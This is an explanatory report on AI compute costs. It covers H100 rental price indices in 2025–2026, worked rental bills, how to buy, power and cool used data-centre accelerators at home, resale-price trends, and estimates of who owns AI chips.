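H100 rental prices fell for more than two years and then rose. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also arranges rentals, publishes a composite of market prices, which fell from $6.62 per GPU-hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. One-year contracts, which were always cheaper, cost between $2.70 and $3.40 in the first half of 2023 and reached their lowest price in October 2025.

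SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts that low at $1.70 and the March 2026 price at $2.35, a rise of almost 40% in five months. On-demand machines of every type had sold out by then. Short-term rents then rose too, with the H100 going from just under $2 in January to near $3 in August, according to figures from the price-data company Silicon Data in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that on 1 October the neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand rates from $3.85 to $4.50 for the H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for the B200.

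Reported H100 rental prices depend heavily on whether they come from completed rentals or advertisements. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. AIMultiple, which publishes Sarı's index, gives an advertised median of $3.92 for November.

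| Date | H100 price per GPU-hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| January 2026 | just under $2 | Silicon Data's rental price | World Journal |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| August 2026 | near $3 | Silicon Data's rental price | World Journal |
| September 2026 | $3.39 | Median of advertised on-demand prices | Narahari |
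| 1 October 2026 | $4.50 | Nebius's on-demand price | Asianet Newsable |
| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed neocloud rentals | EconoTimes |
| 12–18 October 2026 | $3.53 | Median of advertised on-demand prices | EconoTimes |
| November | $3.92 | Median of advertised on-demand prices | AIMultiple |

China has a rental market for H100s too, despite US export controls. In September 2026 the price service Shanghai Metals Market recorded rents of up to 87,000 yuan a month for a full H100 server in the Yangtze River Delta. This is 15.1 yuan per GPU-hour, or about $2.25 at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. Because this price is for a whole server rented by the month, it is more comparable to American contract prices than to the on-demand price of a single card. One customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for a three-month rental and still found no server.

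### Why the indices disagree

The index of completed rentals gives more weight to large customers, who negotiate lower prices. An advertised median counts every listing, including expensive ones that few people take. A private customer renting one card will usually pay close to the advertised price, so that is the better figure for budgeting.

Advertised prices also react late. SemiAnalysis explains that providers set an on-demand rate, keep it fixed as machines fill up or empty, and then change it all at once. Its composite barely moved between July 2025 and March 2026, even though one-year contract prices rose sharply in the second half of that period. A posted price may therefore look stable during a shortage because nothing is left to rent at that price.

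Confusion about rents sometimes comes from conflicting reports. On 23 October 2026, Sternstein (2026) published charts of Ornn's rental data in Andreessen Horowitz's *Charts of the Week*. These charts are the source of Asianet Newsable's report that rents had risen 35% since January for the H100 and 160% for the H200. A Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54% and 143% instead.

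The Russian article reports rises of 9% to 143%, but these figures probably come from the wrong chart. Sternstein gives the same range, but uses it to show how far current rents exceed what they would be if they had fallen steadily over six years. The 35% figure is therefore the better one for the rise in H100 rents since January.

The companies behind these numbers also have different interests. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, Ornn both publishes prices and brokers rentals, and Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund led a $33 million investment in the company in June. Silicon Data collects prices from about 100 sources and does not broker rentals. S&P Global Energy has since started assessing US prices daily, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible H100s, which should make comparisons easier.

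### Why older chips became more expensive

H100 rents rose, although most observers in 2025 had expected them to fall as the newer Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis gives several reasons for the rise. Demand for inference grew quickly, partly because of open-weight models and partly because AI agents make many model calls for each task. Memory prices also rose sharply, which made servers more expensive and led some operators to delay or cancel new ones. Customers who already had H100s renewed their contracts, which kept the machines off the market. The H100 also remained good value for training.

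Sternstein's data show token use rising sharply from spring 2026, which fits this account, but they cover only a small part of the market and cannot separate the effect of higher demand from that of fewer new servers. Sternstein notes that A100 and H100 rents have spent more time below the six-year depreciation line than above it, so one good year doesn't prove that old chips hold their value.

Rental prices for the newest chips were falling by November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that the price of a B300 fell from $7.72 per GPU-hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. New US restrictions had left Asian data centres with capacity they could no longer rent to Chinese customers. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports a 10% fall in B300 and GB300 contract prices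 for the month.

SpaceX, which rents out its own data centres, cut its Blackwell price for small clusters from about $15 to between $10 and $12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said prices were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but still rising for large, well-connected clusters. Musk has an interest in describing demand as strong, but if he is right, private customers are in the part of the market where prices are falling. There is no clear sign yet that H100 prices have fallen along with those of newer chips.

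### Two worked bills

Suppose someone wants to run a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits over a weekend to answer a long list of questions. The weights take 42 GB, so one H100 is enough. Renting one costs $2.89 an hour on RunPod's Secure Cloud, and the customer keeps it for 48 hours, from Friday evening to Sunday evening. For 18 of those hours, the customer is installing software, fixing errors or asleep, unaware that the program has crashed.

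The second customer rents a CoreWeave node for a week at $49.24 an hour and keeps it busy 80% of the time. Both bills include disk space at an assumed price of $0.10 per GB per month, with 200 GB for the first customer and 5,000 GB for the second.

| | One H100 for a weekend | Eight H100s for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 30 hours, $87 | 134 hours, $6,598 |
| Idle time | 18 hours, $52 | 34 hours, $1,674 |
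| Disk | $1 | $115 |
| Total | $140 | $8,387 |
| Cost per working GPU-hour | $4.67 | $7.82 |

Storage hardly affects either bill, but idle time matters a great deal. The weekend customer pays 62% more per working hour than the advertised rate. Some providers also charge separately for ordinary processors and memory, so the full quotation is a better guide to the price than the GPU rate alone.

The choice of provider affects the cost even more. The weekend would cost about $97 on RunPod's Community Cloud and $336 on Azure. A week on a node would cost about $3,669 at Akash's rate, $6,048 at Nebius's new rate and $16,518 on Azure, excluding storage.

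The cost per token also depends on how many questions the customer runs at once. A card answering one question at a time, at half its theoretical decode speed, produces about 24 tokens a second, or 2.6 million in 30 hours. This works out at $54 per million tokens. Sending 32 short questions in a batch cuts the cost to about $2 per million.

### What goes wrong

The most common expensive mistake is probably leaving a machine running. If the weekend customer forgets to shut down the card until the following Friday, the extra 120 hours cost $347, more than twice the planned bill. Leaving the node running for an extra day costs $1,182. The safest precaution is a script that shuts the machine down when the job ends. Prepaid credit also limits the loss, but some services delete the disk when the credit runs out. Customers usually keep paying for the disk after they stop a machine, and the second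 customer's 5,000 GB would cost $500 a month until deleted.

Interruptible machines cause trouble when a program doesn't save its progress. If the provider takes back a $1.70-an-hour machine 35 hours into a 40-hour fine-tuning run and the customer has to start again, the run takes 75 hours and costs $127.50. An on-demand machine at $3.39 an hour would have cost $135.60, so the customer loses almost all of the saving and about a day and a half. A checkpoint, a saved copy of everything needed to resume training, limits the loss to the time since the last save, provided it is on a disk that survives the interruption. For inference, it is enough to write each answer to such a disk as soon as it is complete.

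Stock can run out in the middle of a project. When SemiAnalysis looked for eight H100 or H200 nodes in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had none. A single card is easier to find, but a customer who stops a machine overnight may find in the morning that somebody else has rented the GPU. It helps to have accounts with two providers, with any quota approved in advance, and to package the software so that it runs on either. The second account also helps if a provider closes, as Spheron notes that several of the cheap European services recommended in 2025 have done.

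A slow connection wastes money before the job starts. The 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3 is 404 GB. Downloading it takes 54 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, which costs $44 on the CoreWeave node, and nine hours at 100 megabits per second, which costs $442. Keeping the file on the provider's disk would cost about $40 a month at the rate assumed above, but the disk has to be fast too. At 200 MB per second, loading the model into the accelerators' memory takes 34 minutes, and the customer pays for that time again after every crash. Many providers let customers copy files to the disk from a cheap machine without a GPU, which is the best time to measure the disk's speed.

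## Buying an accelerator and running it at home

Someone who owns an accelerator pays only for electricity while it sits idle, and nobody else can book it. But the owner has to do the work that a data centre would otherwise do: choosing a card or module, checking the seller, supplying power, building the cooling, and testing everything while the hardware can still be returned.

### Choosing a card

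A PCIe card is the much easier choice for a first purchase, but it may not work even if the computer has a free slot. Many of these cards need a motherboard setting called "Above 4G decoding", which lets the computer address a large block of graphics memory. The blog post *AMD Radeon Instinct MI50-32GB* (2025) describes an MI50, an AMD card from 2018, that without this setting crashed every test machine or stopped it from booting. The blogger had to buy a new motherboard.

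The case needs room for the card and for a fan and duct behind it. In the August 2026 forum thread *Cooling an AMD Instinct MI210 for local inference*, Zarathustra[H] found that the usual ready-made fan shrouds made the MI210 too long even for a large server case.

Software support is also worth checking before buying, because a lack of it is one reason the oldest cards are cheap. AMD has dropped the MI50 from current ROCm releases, and Nvidia's newer drivers no longer support the V100, released in 2017.

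### Checking the seller

A second-hand accelerator usually comes with little warranty protection. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) found that two American resellers offer warranties of 90 days to three years on some hardware, but that the longer ones cover only the first buyer. Nvidia publishes no standard warranty period for its data-centre cards, so a buyer has to check each card through the company's warranty form.

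It makes sense to ask the seller for the serial number, a screenshot of the card running with its full memory visible, and an account of where it has been. Some cards taken from one manufacturer's servers reportedly don't work in other machines, so a test in an ordinary PC is better evidence than a test in the original server. The right to return the card matters most, because photographs can't show whether the memory is failing.

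Prices differ widely even for identical hardware, so a patient buyer can save a lot. In one forum thread that IntuitionLabs cites, a commenter had seen 32 GB V100 cards sell for $600 to $1,200.

### Supplying power

An ordinary American household circuit can carry 15 A at 120 V, or 1,800 W. The usual limit for a load that runs for hours is 80% of that, or 1,440 W. A European circuit of 16 A at 230 V can carry about 3,700 W. Everything else on the circuit counts towards these limits.

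Either circuit can easily power one card. A PC with a 300 W MI210 and 150 W for its other parts draws about 500 W at the wall, allowing for losses in the power supply. Three 350 W H100 cards in a machine that uses another 200 W would draw about 1,390 W, which is just within the American circuit's limit. A fourth card would exceed it.

The power supply needs the right cables as well as enough watts. Some data-centre cards, including Nvidia's A100, take the 8-pin plug that PCs use for the main processor. That plug looks much like the graphics-card plug but is wired differently, so the wrong adapter can destroy the card.

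Owners can also lower a card's power limit in software. The MI50 blogger cut the limit on two cards from 225 W to 180 W each, which reduced prompt-processing speed by about 10% and barely affected generation speed. This matches the earlier arithmetic for decode. The whole machine usually drew 270 to 330 W at the wall and never more than 500 W.

### Why a passive card overheats

A passively cooled card encloses closely spaced metal fins in a tunnel. Air must pass between the fins to remove heat, but the narrow gaps resist the flow. In a server, a row of powerful fans pushes air into one end of the tunnel, and the chassis leaves few paths around the card. Desktop case fans produce much less pressure, so most of their air flows around the card instead of through it.

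Moving a lot of air through the case is therefore not enough. Zarathustra[H] put a bare MI210 in a Supermicro server case with three strong 120 mm fans. The card was idle, but the driver reported overheating while the machine was still booting and shut it down.

The remedy is a duct that forces all of a fan's air through the fins. Zarathustra[H] made one from pieces of a plastic cutting board and foil tape, with an 80 mm server fan at the end. The idle card settled at 54 °C with the fan at about 2,200 revolutions per minute, and at 44 °C with the fan at about 6,000. A fan's pressure rises roughly with the square of its speed, so the faster setting gives about seven times the pressure.

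Cruver, in *An Affordable AI Server*, had a similar experience with two MI60s, which are larger versions of the MI50. In a normal PC case, such cards slow down within minutes to avoid damage. He printed a duct, put a 120 mm fan in front of the cards and a 92 mm fan behind them, and wrote a script that speeds up the fans when the cards are busy. The temperature at the hottest point on the chips fell from 97 °C to about 80 °C.

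A fan can fit inside the MI50's cover. The blogger cut an opening with a rotary tool, fitted a 75 mm fan and closed the gaps at the back with foam. With the fan at a bearable noise level, the card still reached 100 to 104 °C on long prompts, partly because the motherboard controlled the fan badly. A small separate controller, with its sensor where the air leaves the heat sink, fixed this, and the card stopped slowing down.

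### Noise

Noise often determines whether somebody keeps using the card. Bild's *Hacking a Server-Grade NVIDIA GPU Into a Home Desktop* describes a V100 module that Oscar Molnar fitted in his PC in 2026. The cooler on its adapter board measured 82 dB, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner. Molnar found that the fan accepted ordinary speed signals, so he made a cable to connect it to the motherboard. This made the fan much quieter while keeping the chip below 50 °C under load.

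Small fans have to spin very fast to produce enough pressure. Another member of Zarathustra[H]'s forum recommended two 40 mm fans at 15,000 to 25,000 revolutions per minute, and Zarathustra[H] worried about hearing them through several closed doors. A larger fan with a well-sealed duct can reach the same pressure at a lower speed, so it suits a home better. A separate room also helps, provided the heat can escape, because a machine drawing 500 W warms a closed room as a small electric heater would.

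### Testing it

The first test is whether the computer recognises the card and all its memory. The card should then run at full load for at least an hour while the owner watches the processor and memory temperatures. Chatting with a model is a poor stress test because decode leaves the processor partly idle. Long prompts, image generation and large matrix multiplications produce more heat.

Zarathustra[H] saw at most about 55 °C under load, which is a good result, but the benchmark posted in the thread lasted only nine seconds, and a heat sink needs several minutes to warm up fully. Memory temperature deserves particular attention because the memory may fail before the processor. A forum member put the MI210's memory limit at 85 °C, which is a safer target than the 94 °C that the card's own driver lists as critical.

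Speed is a less reliable sign of a fault. Zarathustra[H]'s card produced about 44 tokens a second for one user with an 8-bit model that has about 3.8 billion active parameters, although the card's bandwidth would allow about 420. The most likely cause was missing software rather than a damaged card, since ten simultaneous requests brought the total to 144 tokens a second. Comparing a card's speed with another owner's result on the same model and software is more informative than comparing it with the theoretical ceiling.

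### Modules and adapter boards

Second-hand modules are cheaper than cards because few people have a server board to plug them into. IntuitionLabs cites a commenter who had seen A100 modules for as little as $2,500 "since most can't do anything with them". The year before, a seller had asked $4,500 for an A100 card.

Other companies sell adapter boards for some older Nvidia modules. Molnar's V100 uses SXM2, an early version of the SXM format, and his board connects it to a normal PCIe slot. The module cost about $250 and has 16 GB of memory with 900 GB/s of bandwidth. Bild reports that Molnar combined it with his existing 16 GB gaming card and ran a quantised 27-billion-parameter model at 32 tokens a second.

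AMD's OAM modules are harder to use. In May 2026 the MI250, which has 128 GB, was reportedly on sale for $1,250 to $1,400, but hobbyists had no working AMD driver for the converters. If somebody solved that problem, the MI250 would be one of the best bargains available per gigabyte. Until then, a cheap OAM module is useful only to someone who also has a server board for it.

An H100 module would be harder to run at home than a V100 because it draws up to 700 W. The adapter has to supply that power safely, and the cooler has to remove the resulting heat. A module on a simple PCIe adapter also loses its NVLink connection, so two modules in one PC communicate much more slowly than they would in a server.

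### How prices fall with age

Old accelerators eventually become very cheap, but their prices fall slowly at first. The prices below come from owners, sellers and vendors, and the H100 listings are from Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). Most of the other prices are asking prices, and IntuitionLabs warns that its figures are not a record of completed sales.

| Accelerator | Year | Second-hand or listed price | Date of price | Price per GB | Source |
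|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 module, 16 GB | 2017 | $250 | 2026 | $16 | Bild |
| V100S card, 32 GB | 2019 | $750–800 | August 2026 | $23–25 | IntuitionLabs |
| MI50, 32 GB | 2018 | $250 | late 2025 | $8 | *AMD Radeon Instinct MI50-32GB* |
| MI60, 32 GB | 2018 | $500 | 2025 or later | $16 | Cruver |
| A100 card, 40 GB | 2020 | $4,500 | April 2025 | $113 | IntuitionLabs |
| MI210, 64 GB | 2022 | $4,000 | August 2026 | $63 | Zarathustra[H] |
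| H100 PCIe, 80 GB, used | 2022 | $16,000–20,000 | third quarter of 2026 | $200–250 | IntuitionLabs |
| H100, 80 GB, card or module | 2022 | $25,000–35,000 | July 2026 | $313–438 | Spheron |

The MI210 and the H100 came out in the same year, but the H100 costs at least four times as much. The H100's much faster arithmetic and AMD's smaller following among programmers probably explain part of the gap. The MI210 figure is the least reliable in the table because it comes from a passing remark by another member of the forum. A new machine with an MI210 is far more expensive. Ace Computers' *Neuron Instinct MI210 Workstation* starts at $35,948, although this includes a 64-core processor and 256 GB of ordinary memory.

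Valuations of Nvidia hardware disagree even more. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (April 2026) puts the A100 at $10,000 to $15,000 and the H100 at $25,000 to $30,000. Barkr values hardware for lenders and says that equipment is worth more installed in a working data centre than sitting in a warehouse, so a hobbyist buying one loose card can expect to pay less. Barkr's early data also suggest that eight-GPU nodes sell about four times faster than single cards, which gives a buyer of one card some room to negotiate.

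Demand from hobbyists can raise the price of a cheap, obscure card. The MI50 blogger bought one for about $250, but most sellers soon wanted €380 to €450. The blogger got a second card at the old price only because the first seller had one returned. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reported in October 2026 that 32 GB V100s were selling at a premium of about $200, nine years after the chip's release.

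### When H100s will reach hobbyists

The V100 gives a rough idea of how long an H100 may take to become affordable. A V100 cost about $10,000 in 2017, according to a commenter in the discussion *I Put a Datacenter GPU in My Gaming PC for £200*. A refurbished 32 GB card now costs about 8% of that. If a $30,000 H100 lost value at the same rate, it would cost about $2,400 in 2031.

A100 prices suggest a similar delay. A five-year-old 40 GB card was on offer for about 40% of its new price. At the same percentage, a five-year-old H100 would cost about $12,000 in 2027, still too much for most private buyers.

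High rents could push these dates back. An H100 rented out for 70% of the year at $2 an hour earns about $12,300 before electricity and other costs. It would make no sense to sell it for $2,400 while rents stay that high. Barkr notes that Microsoft kept its V100 machines in service for about seven and a half years. With old chips in such demand, H100 owners have good reason to keep theirs at least as long.

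Resale prices don't simply follow rents. Barkr's index of resale prices reached a record in March 2026, when H100 rents were 60 to 70% below their 2024 peak. Barkr argues that buyers pay for lasting control of the hardware, while rents reflect the shortage at a given moment. Barkr has an interest in showing lenders that GPUs hold their value, but resale prices and rents did move differently.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that a strong second-hand market is an illusion. Buyers of used H100s need power, cooling and expertise, so most of them are the same companies that would be selling. Once newer chips are plentiful, a data centre with limited power would do better to replace its H100s, almost regardless of the rent they could earn. This has not happened yet, but if it did, many modules could reach the market at once. Hobbyists would then need a cheap adapter board more than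 a further drop in module prices.

It therefore seems reasonable to guess that H100s will reach hobbyist prices around 2030, or a year or two later if rental prices stay high. The first affordable ones will probably be modules, because large data centres bought the H100 mainly in that form.

### A GH200 server turned into a desktop

The developer David Noel Ng got H100-class hardware much earlier and more cheaply than this. He found a used server on Reddit with two GH200 superchips, each combining a 72-core Nvidia processor with an H100. Together they had 192 GB of HBM and 960 GB of slower memory. Notebookcheck's *Gamble pays off* reports a price of about $8,000 in December 2025, compared with around $80,000 new.

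The price was unusually low for several reasons. Somebody had converted the server from liquid to air cooling, it was in poor condition, and it no longer fitted a normal rack, so companies had little use for it. Ng lived about two hours from the seller and could inspect it in person. Memory prices were rising so fast that, by the time of the report, the server's 960 GB of memory alone was worth more than he had paid.

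He then had to rebuild it. According to Notebookcheck, he cleaned the boards with a vacuum cleaner and several litres of fluid, installed new water cooling and made repairs. The hardest problem was a faulty temperature sensor that kept crashing the server. At one point its GPU temperature readings reached 16 million degrees. The complete desktop cost about €9,000, according to Ng's *Optimising a 2× GH200 system for Claude Code*.

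Ng used it to run MiniMax-M2.1, an open-weight model with 230 billion parameters, for a coding assistant. The quantised weights take up about 140 GB, so they have to be split across both chips. With four short requests at a time, the machine produced about 78 tokens a second in total, or roughly 20 for each user. With eight requests, the total fell to about 67.

The server came from a rack system but lacked the rack's NVLink hardware, so the connections between its accelerators were slow. Tensor parallelism worked much better on it than pipeline parallelism, which is usually recommended for slow connections. With pipeline parallelism, the server produced only 50 tokens a second with four requests and could not start at the full context length of 163,840 tokens. With tensor parallelism, the cache still held only about 235,000 tokens, so two users could not both use the full context length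 at once.

Ng also timed the assistant on a small task, summarising a code repository and choosing files to inspect. The local model took 39 seconds on average, and Anthropic's paid service took 92. This is weak evidence that the home machine is faster in general, since he ran each only three times, over a satellite internet connection. He also thought the paid model was probably better at complex reasoning.

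Ng saved little on each code review. The assistant's cost summary for one review came to about $1.27, so he calculated that he would need 7,087 reviews to recover the €9,000, treating euros and dollars as equal. That would take about a year and a half at twenty reviews every working day, or about 14 years at two.

If the machine were left on all month and drew 300 W while idle, it would add $43 in electricity costs at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, cancelling the saving from 34 reviews. The hardware's resale value is a better financial reason to buy it than the avoided fees, but few people will find a similar offer.

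### When buying beats renting

A $30,000 H100 costs as much as renting one for 10,000 hours at $3 an hour, or about 14 months of continuous use. In October, EconoTimes reported an hourly price of $2.74 for completed rentals and a median advertised price of $3.53. The break-even point is about 10,900 hours at the lower price and about 8,500 at the higher one.

This leaves out the rest of the machine and its electricity. If the host costs $3,000 and the complete system draws 500 W at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, each hour at home costs $0.10 and saves $2.90. The buyer then breaks even after about 11,400 hours, or nearly 16 months of continuous use, and very few private users have that much work.

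| Purchase | Rental replaced | Hours to break even | Running without a stop | Four hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, $30,000 | H100 at $3.00 | 10,000 | 14 months | 6.8 years |
| Used H100 PCIe, $18,000 | H100 at $3.00 | 6,000 | 8 months | 4.1 years |
| Used MI210, $4,000 | A100 at $1.59 | 2,500 | 3.4 months | 1.7 years |

The table again includes only the cost of the card. The $1.59 an hour is RunPod's price for an A100, as listed by IntuitionLabs, used here because MI210s are rarely available to rent. Including a $1,500 host and $0.09 an hour for electricity, the MI210 breaks even after about 3,700 hours, or five months of continuous use.

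Buying an MI210 looks less attractive when an MI300X can be rented cheaply. At $1.11 an hour, 3,600 hours of MI300X rental cost as much as an MI210. The MI300X has 3.3 times the memory bandwidth, so it can generate about 3.3 times as much text in an hour. The MI210 would have to run for about 11,900 hours, or more than 16 months without a break, to match the output of those 3,600 hours. The case for buying an MI210 depends on whether MI300X rentals are available at such low rates when the customer needs them.

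Resale can shorten all these times. Someone who buys an H100 for $30,000 and sells it two years later for $20,000 has spent a net $10,000, the price of 3,300 rental hours. Barkr estimates that GPUs lose 30 to 40% of their list price in the first year and then hold their value for two to four years. A second-hand buyer may avoid the first-year drop but risks the card failing without a warranty.

Vendors' rules of thumb for when to buy tend to favour what they sell. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, says buying makes sense above roughly 60% use over several years, or more than 14 hours a day. Petronella Tech, in a guide to AI workstations, puts the threshold at only three to four hours a day. Part of the gap arises because the two assume different hardware. The higher threshold is more realistic for an expensive H100, while the lower one can be right for a cheap card that the owner keeps for years.

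### Desktops and workstation cards

Some newer machines avoid most of the cooling work. One type is a small desktop whose processor and GPU share a large pool of ordinary memory. NVIDIA's page *MSI EdgeXpert* lists one built on its GB10 chip, with 128 GB of memory, for $3,999.99. NVIDIA claims it supports models with up to 200 billion parameters. At 0.6 bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes 120 GB, which would leave only 8 GB for everything else.

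The weakness of these desktops is memory bandwidth, about 273 GB/s on the GB10. The next table compares maximum single-user decode speeds for a dense 70-billion-parameter model, which takes 42 GB at 4 bits.

| Option | Price | Accelerator memory | Bandwidth | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two used MI60s | $1,000 | 64 GB | 2 × 1 TB/s | 49 |
| Used MI210 | $4,000 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 38 |
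| GB10 desktop | $4,000 | 128 GB | 0.27 TB/s | 6.5 |
| RTX 5090 workstation | $8,500–9,500 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | does not fit |
| H100 PCIe | $25,000–35,000 | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | 48 |

The accelerator prices exclude the host machine. The workstation price is Petronella Tech's figure for August 2026. Cruver measured about 26 tokens a second with his two MI60s on a model of this size, roughly half the maximum. For this job, a $1,000 pair of old cards can therefore generate text several times faster than a new $4,000 desktop. The desktop does better with large mixture-of-experts models, is quiet, and has a warranty.

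Similar desktops use AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips. In December 2025, Notebookcheck suggested one at $1,530 as an easier alternative to Ng's server. Prices may have risen since then, as Petronella Tech reports that ordinary DDR5 memory kits have become 80 to 110% more expensive since late 2025.

Several of these desktops can run one model together. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) describes four Framework Desktops with 128 GB each, joined by a 5-gigabit network. They ran Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, from a 375 GB file that is nominally 2-bit but averages about 3 bits per parameter. The cluster generated 8 to 9 tokens a second, a comfortable reading speed.

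Processing the prompt is the bigger problem. After some tuning, the cluster took 40 seconds to begin answering a prompt of 4,096 tokens, 90 seconds for 8,192 and almost four minutes for 16,384. It is usable for short questions or overnight work, but frustrating to use with a coding assistant that sends long files. Quantisation this severe may also make the answers worse.

Workstation cards cost more but are much faster. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) built an under-desk machine with four RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q cards. It has 384 GB of GPU memory in total, and the firm says it can train and fine-tune models with up to tens of billions of parameters. For someone who can afford a used H100 card, a single RTX PRO 6000 is usually easier to use at home, because it has 96 GB of memory, a fan and display outputs.

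Desktops with a full data-centre chip are at the top of this range. CRN's *How AI Supercomputing Travels From The Data Center To Your Desktop*, a sponsored article, advertises one with Nvidia's GB300 and up to 784 GB of memory. This is more than double the memory of four RTX PRO 6000s, but only 288 GB of it is HBM. A model that doesn't fit in the HBM will run more slowly, because the rest of the memory is slower.

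AMD has also returned to making cards. In May, AMD (2026) announced the MI350P, a two-slot card with 144 GB of HBM3E and up to 4 TB/s of bandwidth, two and a half times that of the MI210. It could hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits with plenty of space for the cache. AMD did not announce a price. It designed the card for standard air-cooled servers, so anyone who puts one in a desktop will need to build a duct for it too.

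## Who holds AI compute and how to apply for a share

Five American companies own about 70% of the world's AI computing power. Most of them rent out their chips, and governments, firms and charities give some accelerator time to people who apply.

### Ownership by company

The most detailed estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, mostly as its own TPU chips. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives figures from the same analysis for the next four companies. The table shows shares of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running.

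| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | Epoch AI |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | Network World |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% | Network World |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% | Network World |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | Network World |
| All Chinese companies | just over 1 million | 5% | Epoch AI |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% | Epoch AI's *Methodology* |
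| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% | Epoch AI |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 million | 17% | remainder |

The combined share of the first five rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

Nobody keeps a public register of chips, so Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue and typical chip prices to estimate how many the company has sold. Nvidia has said that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half between them. It attributes about 21% of the total to Microsoft, for example.

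Large customers also pay less per chip. If they make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d) times as many chips as the average dollar. With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, this adds 3 to 6% to their chip counts.

Epoch AI could test its estimate of CoreWeave's fleet against the company's reported revenue. It estimated the fleet's size from CoreWeave's disclosed power capacity, then assumed that H100s rent for $2 an hour, newer chips rent for $3, and customers use 80% of the hours. This implies revenue of $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The figures for AMD chips are weaker because they extend 2024 estimates that assigned most Instinct sales to Meta and Microsoft.

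The "everyone else" row includes dozens of smaller neoclouds, national projects, companies such as Tesla, and private owners of H100s. Epoch AI counts only data-centre chips, so its figures exclude the gaming cards that most private users own.

The H100-equivalent ignores memory, so it suits training better than inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, one unit is the H100's peak speed in dense 8-bit arithmetic. An MI300X counts as 1.3, but an MI210 counts as only 0.09 because it runs 8-bit arithmetic no faster than 16-bit. Eleven MI210s therefore count as about one H100, although together they have 704 GB of memory. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

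OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, and Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so its ownership figures don't show who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five used roughly 6.1 million, or 38% of the chips then running. The rest were used to recommend videos, rank advertisements and serve other cloud customers, including people who rent a single card for a short time.

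### Nvidia buys Hugging Face

Most people who download an open-weight model get it from Hugging Face, whose website hosts the files and instructions for running them. In September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported.

Nvidia has little reason to restrict downloads, since most people who run open models use its hardware. It is easier to imagine Hugging Face gradually favouring Nvidia hardware. Hugging Face also maintains widely used software for loading and training models, and AMD users would suffer if new features worked on CUDA months before they worked on ROCm. Hugging Face's model pages currently list AMD servers beside Nvidia ones, and a change to those listings would be an early sign of such favouritism.

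Anyone whose project depends on a particular model should keep a copy of the weights and the licence. A hard drive at home is usually the cheapest place to store them. Other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, host many of the same models.

### Where the chips are

A company's chips may not be in the country where it has its headquarters, so Epoch AI also counts computing power by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, went to China.

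This count relies mainly on customs records, which is possible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models. Customs records can mislead when chips pass through a server factory in a third country before reaching their owner.

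*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, researchers linked to the Oxford Internet Institute, counts places instead of chips. It starts from the idea that a state can regulate the AI hardware on its own territory, so it looks for countries where public cloud companies offer accelerators. Countries in the "Compute North" host chips suited to training, while those in the "Compute South" have only chips suited to inference.

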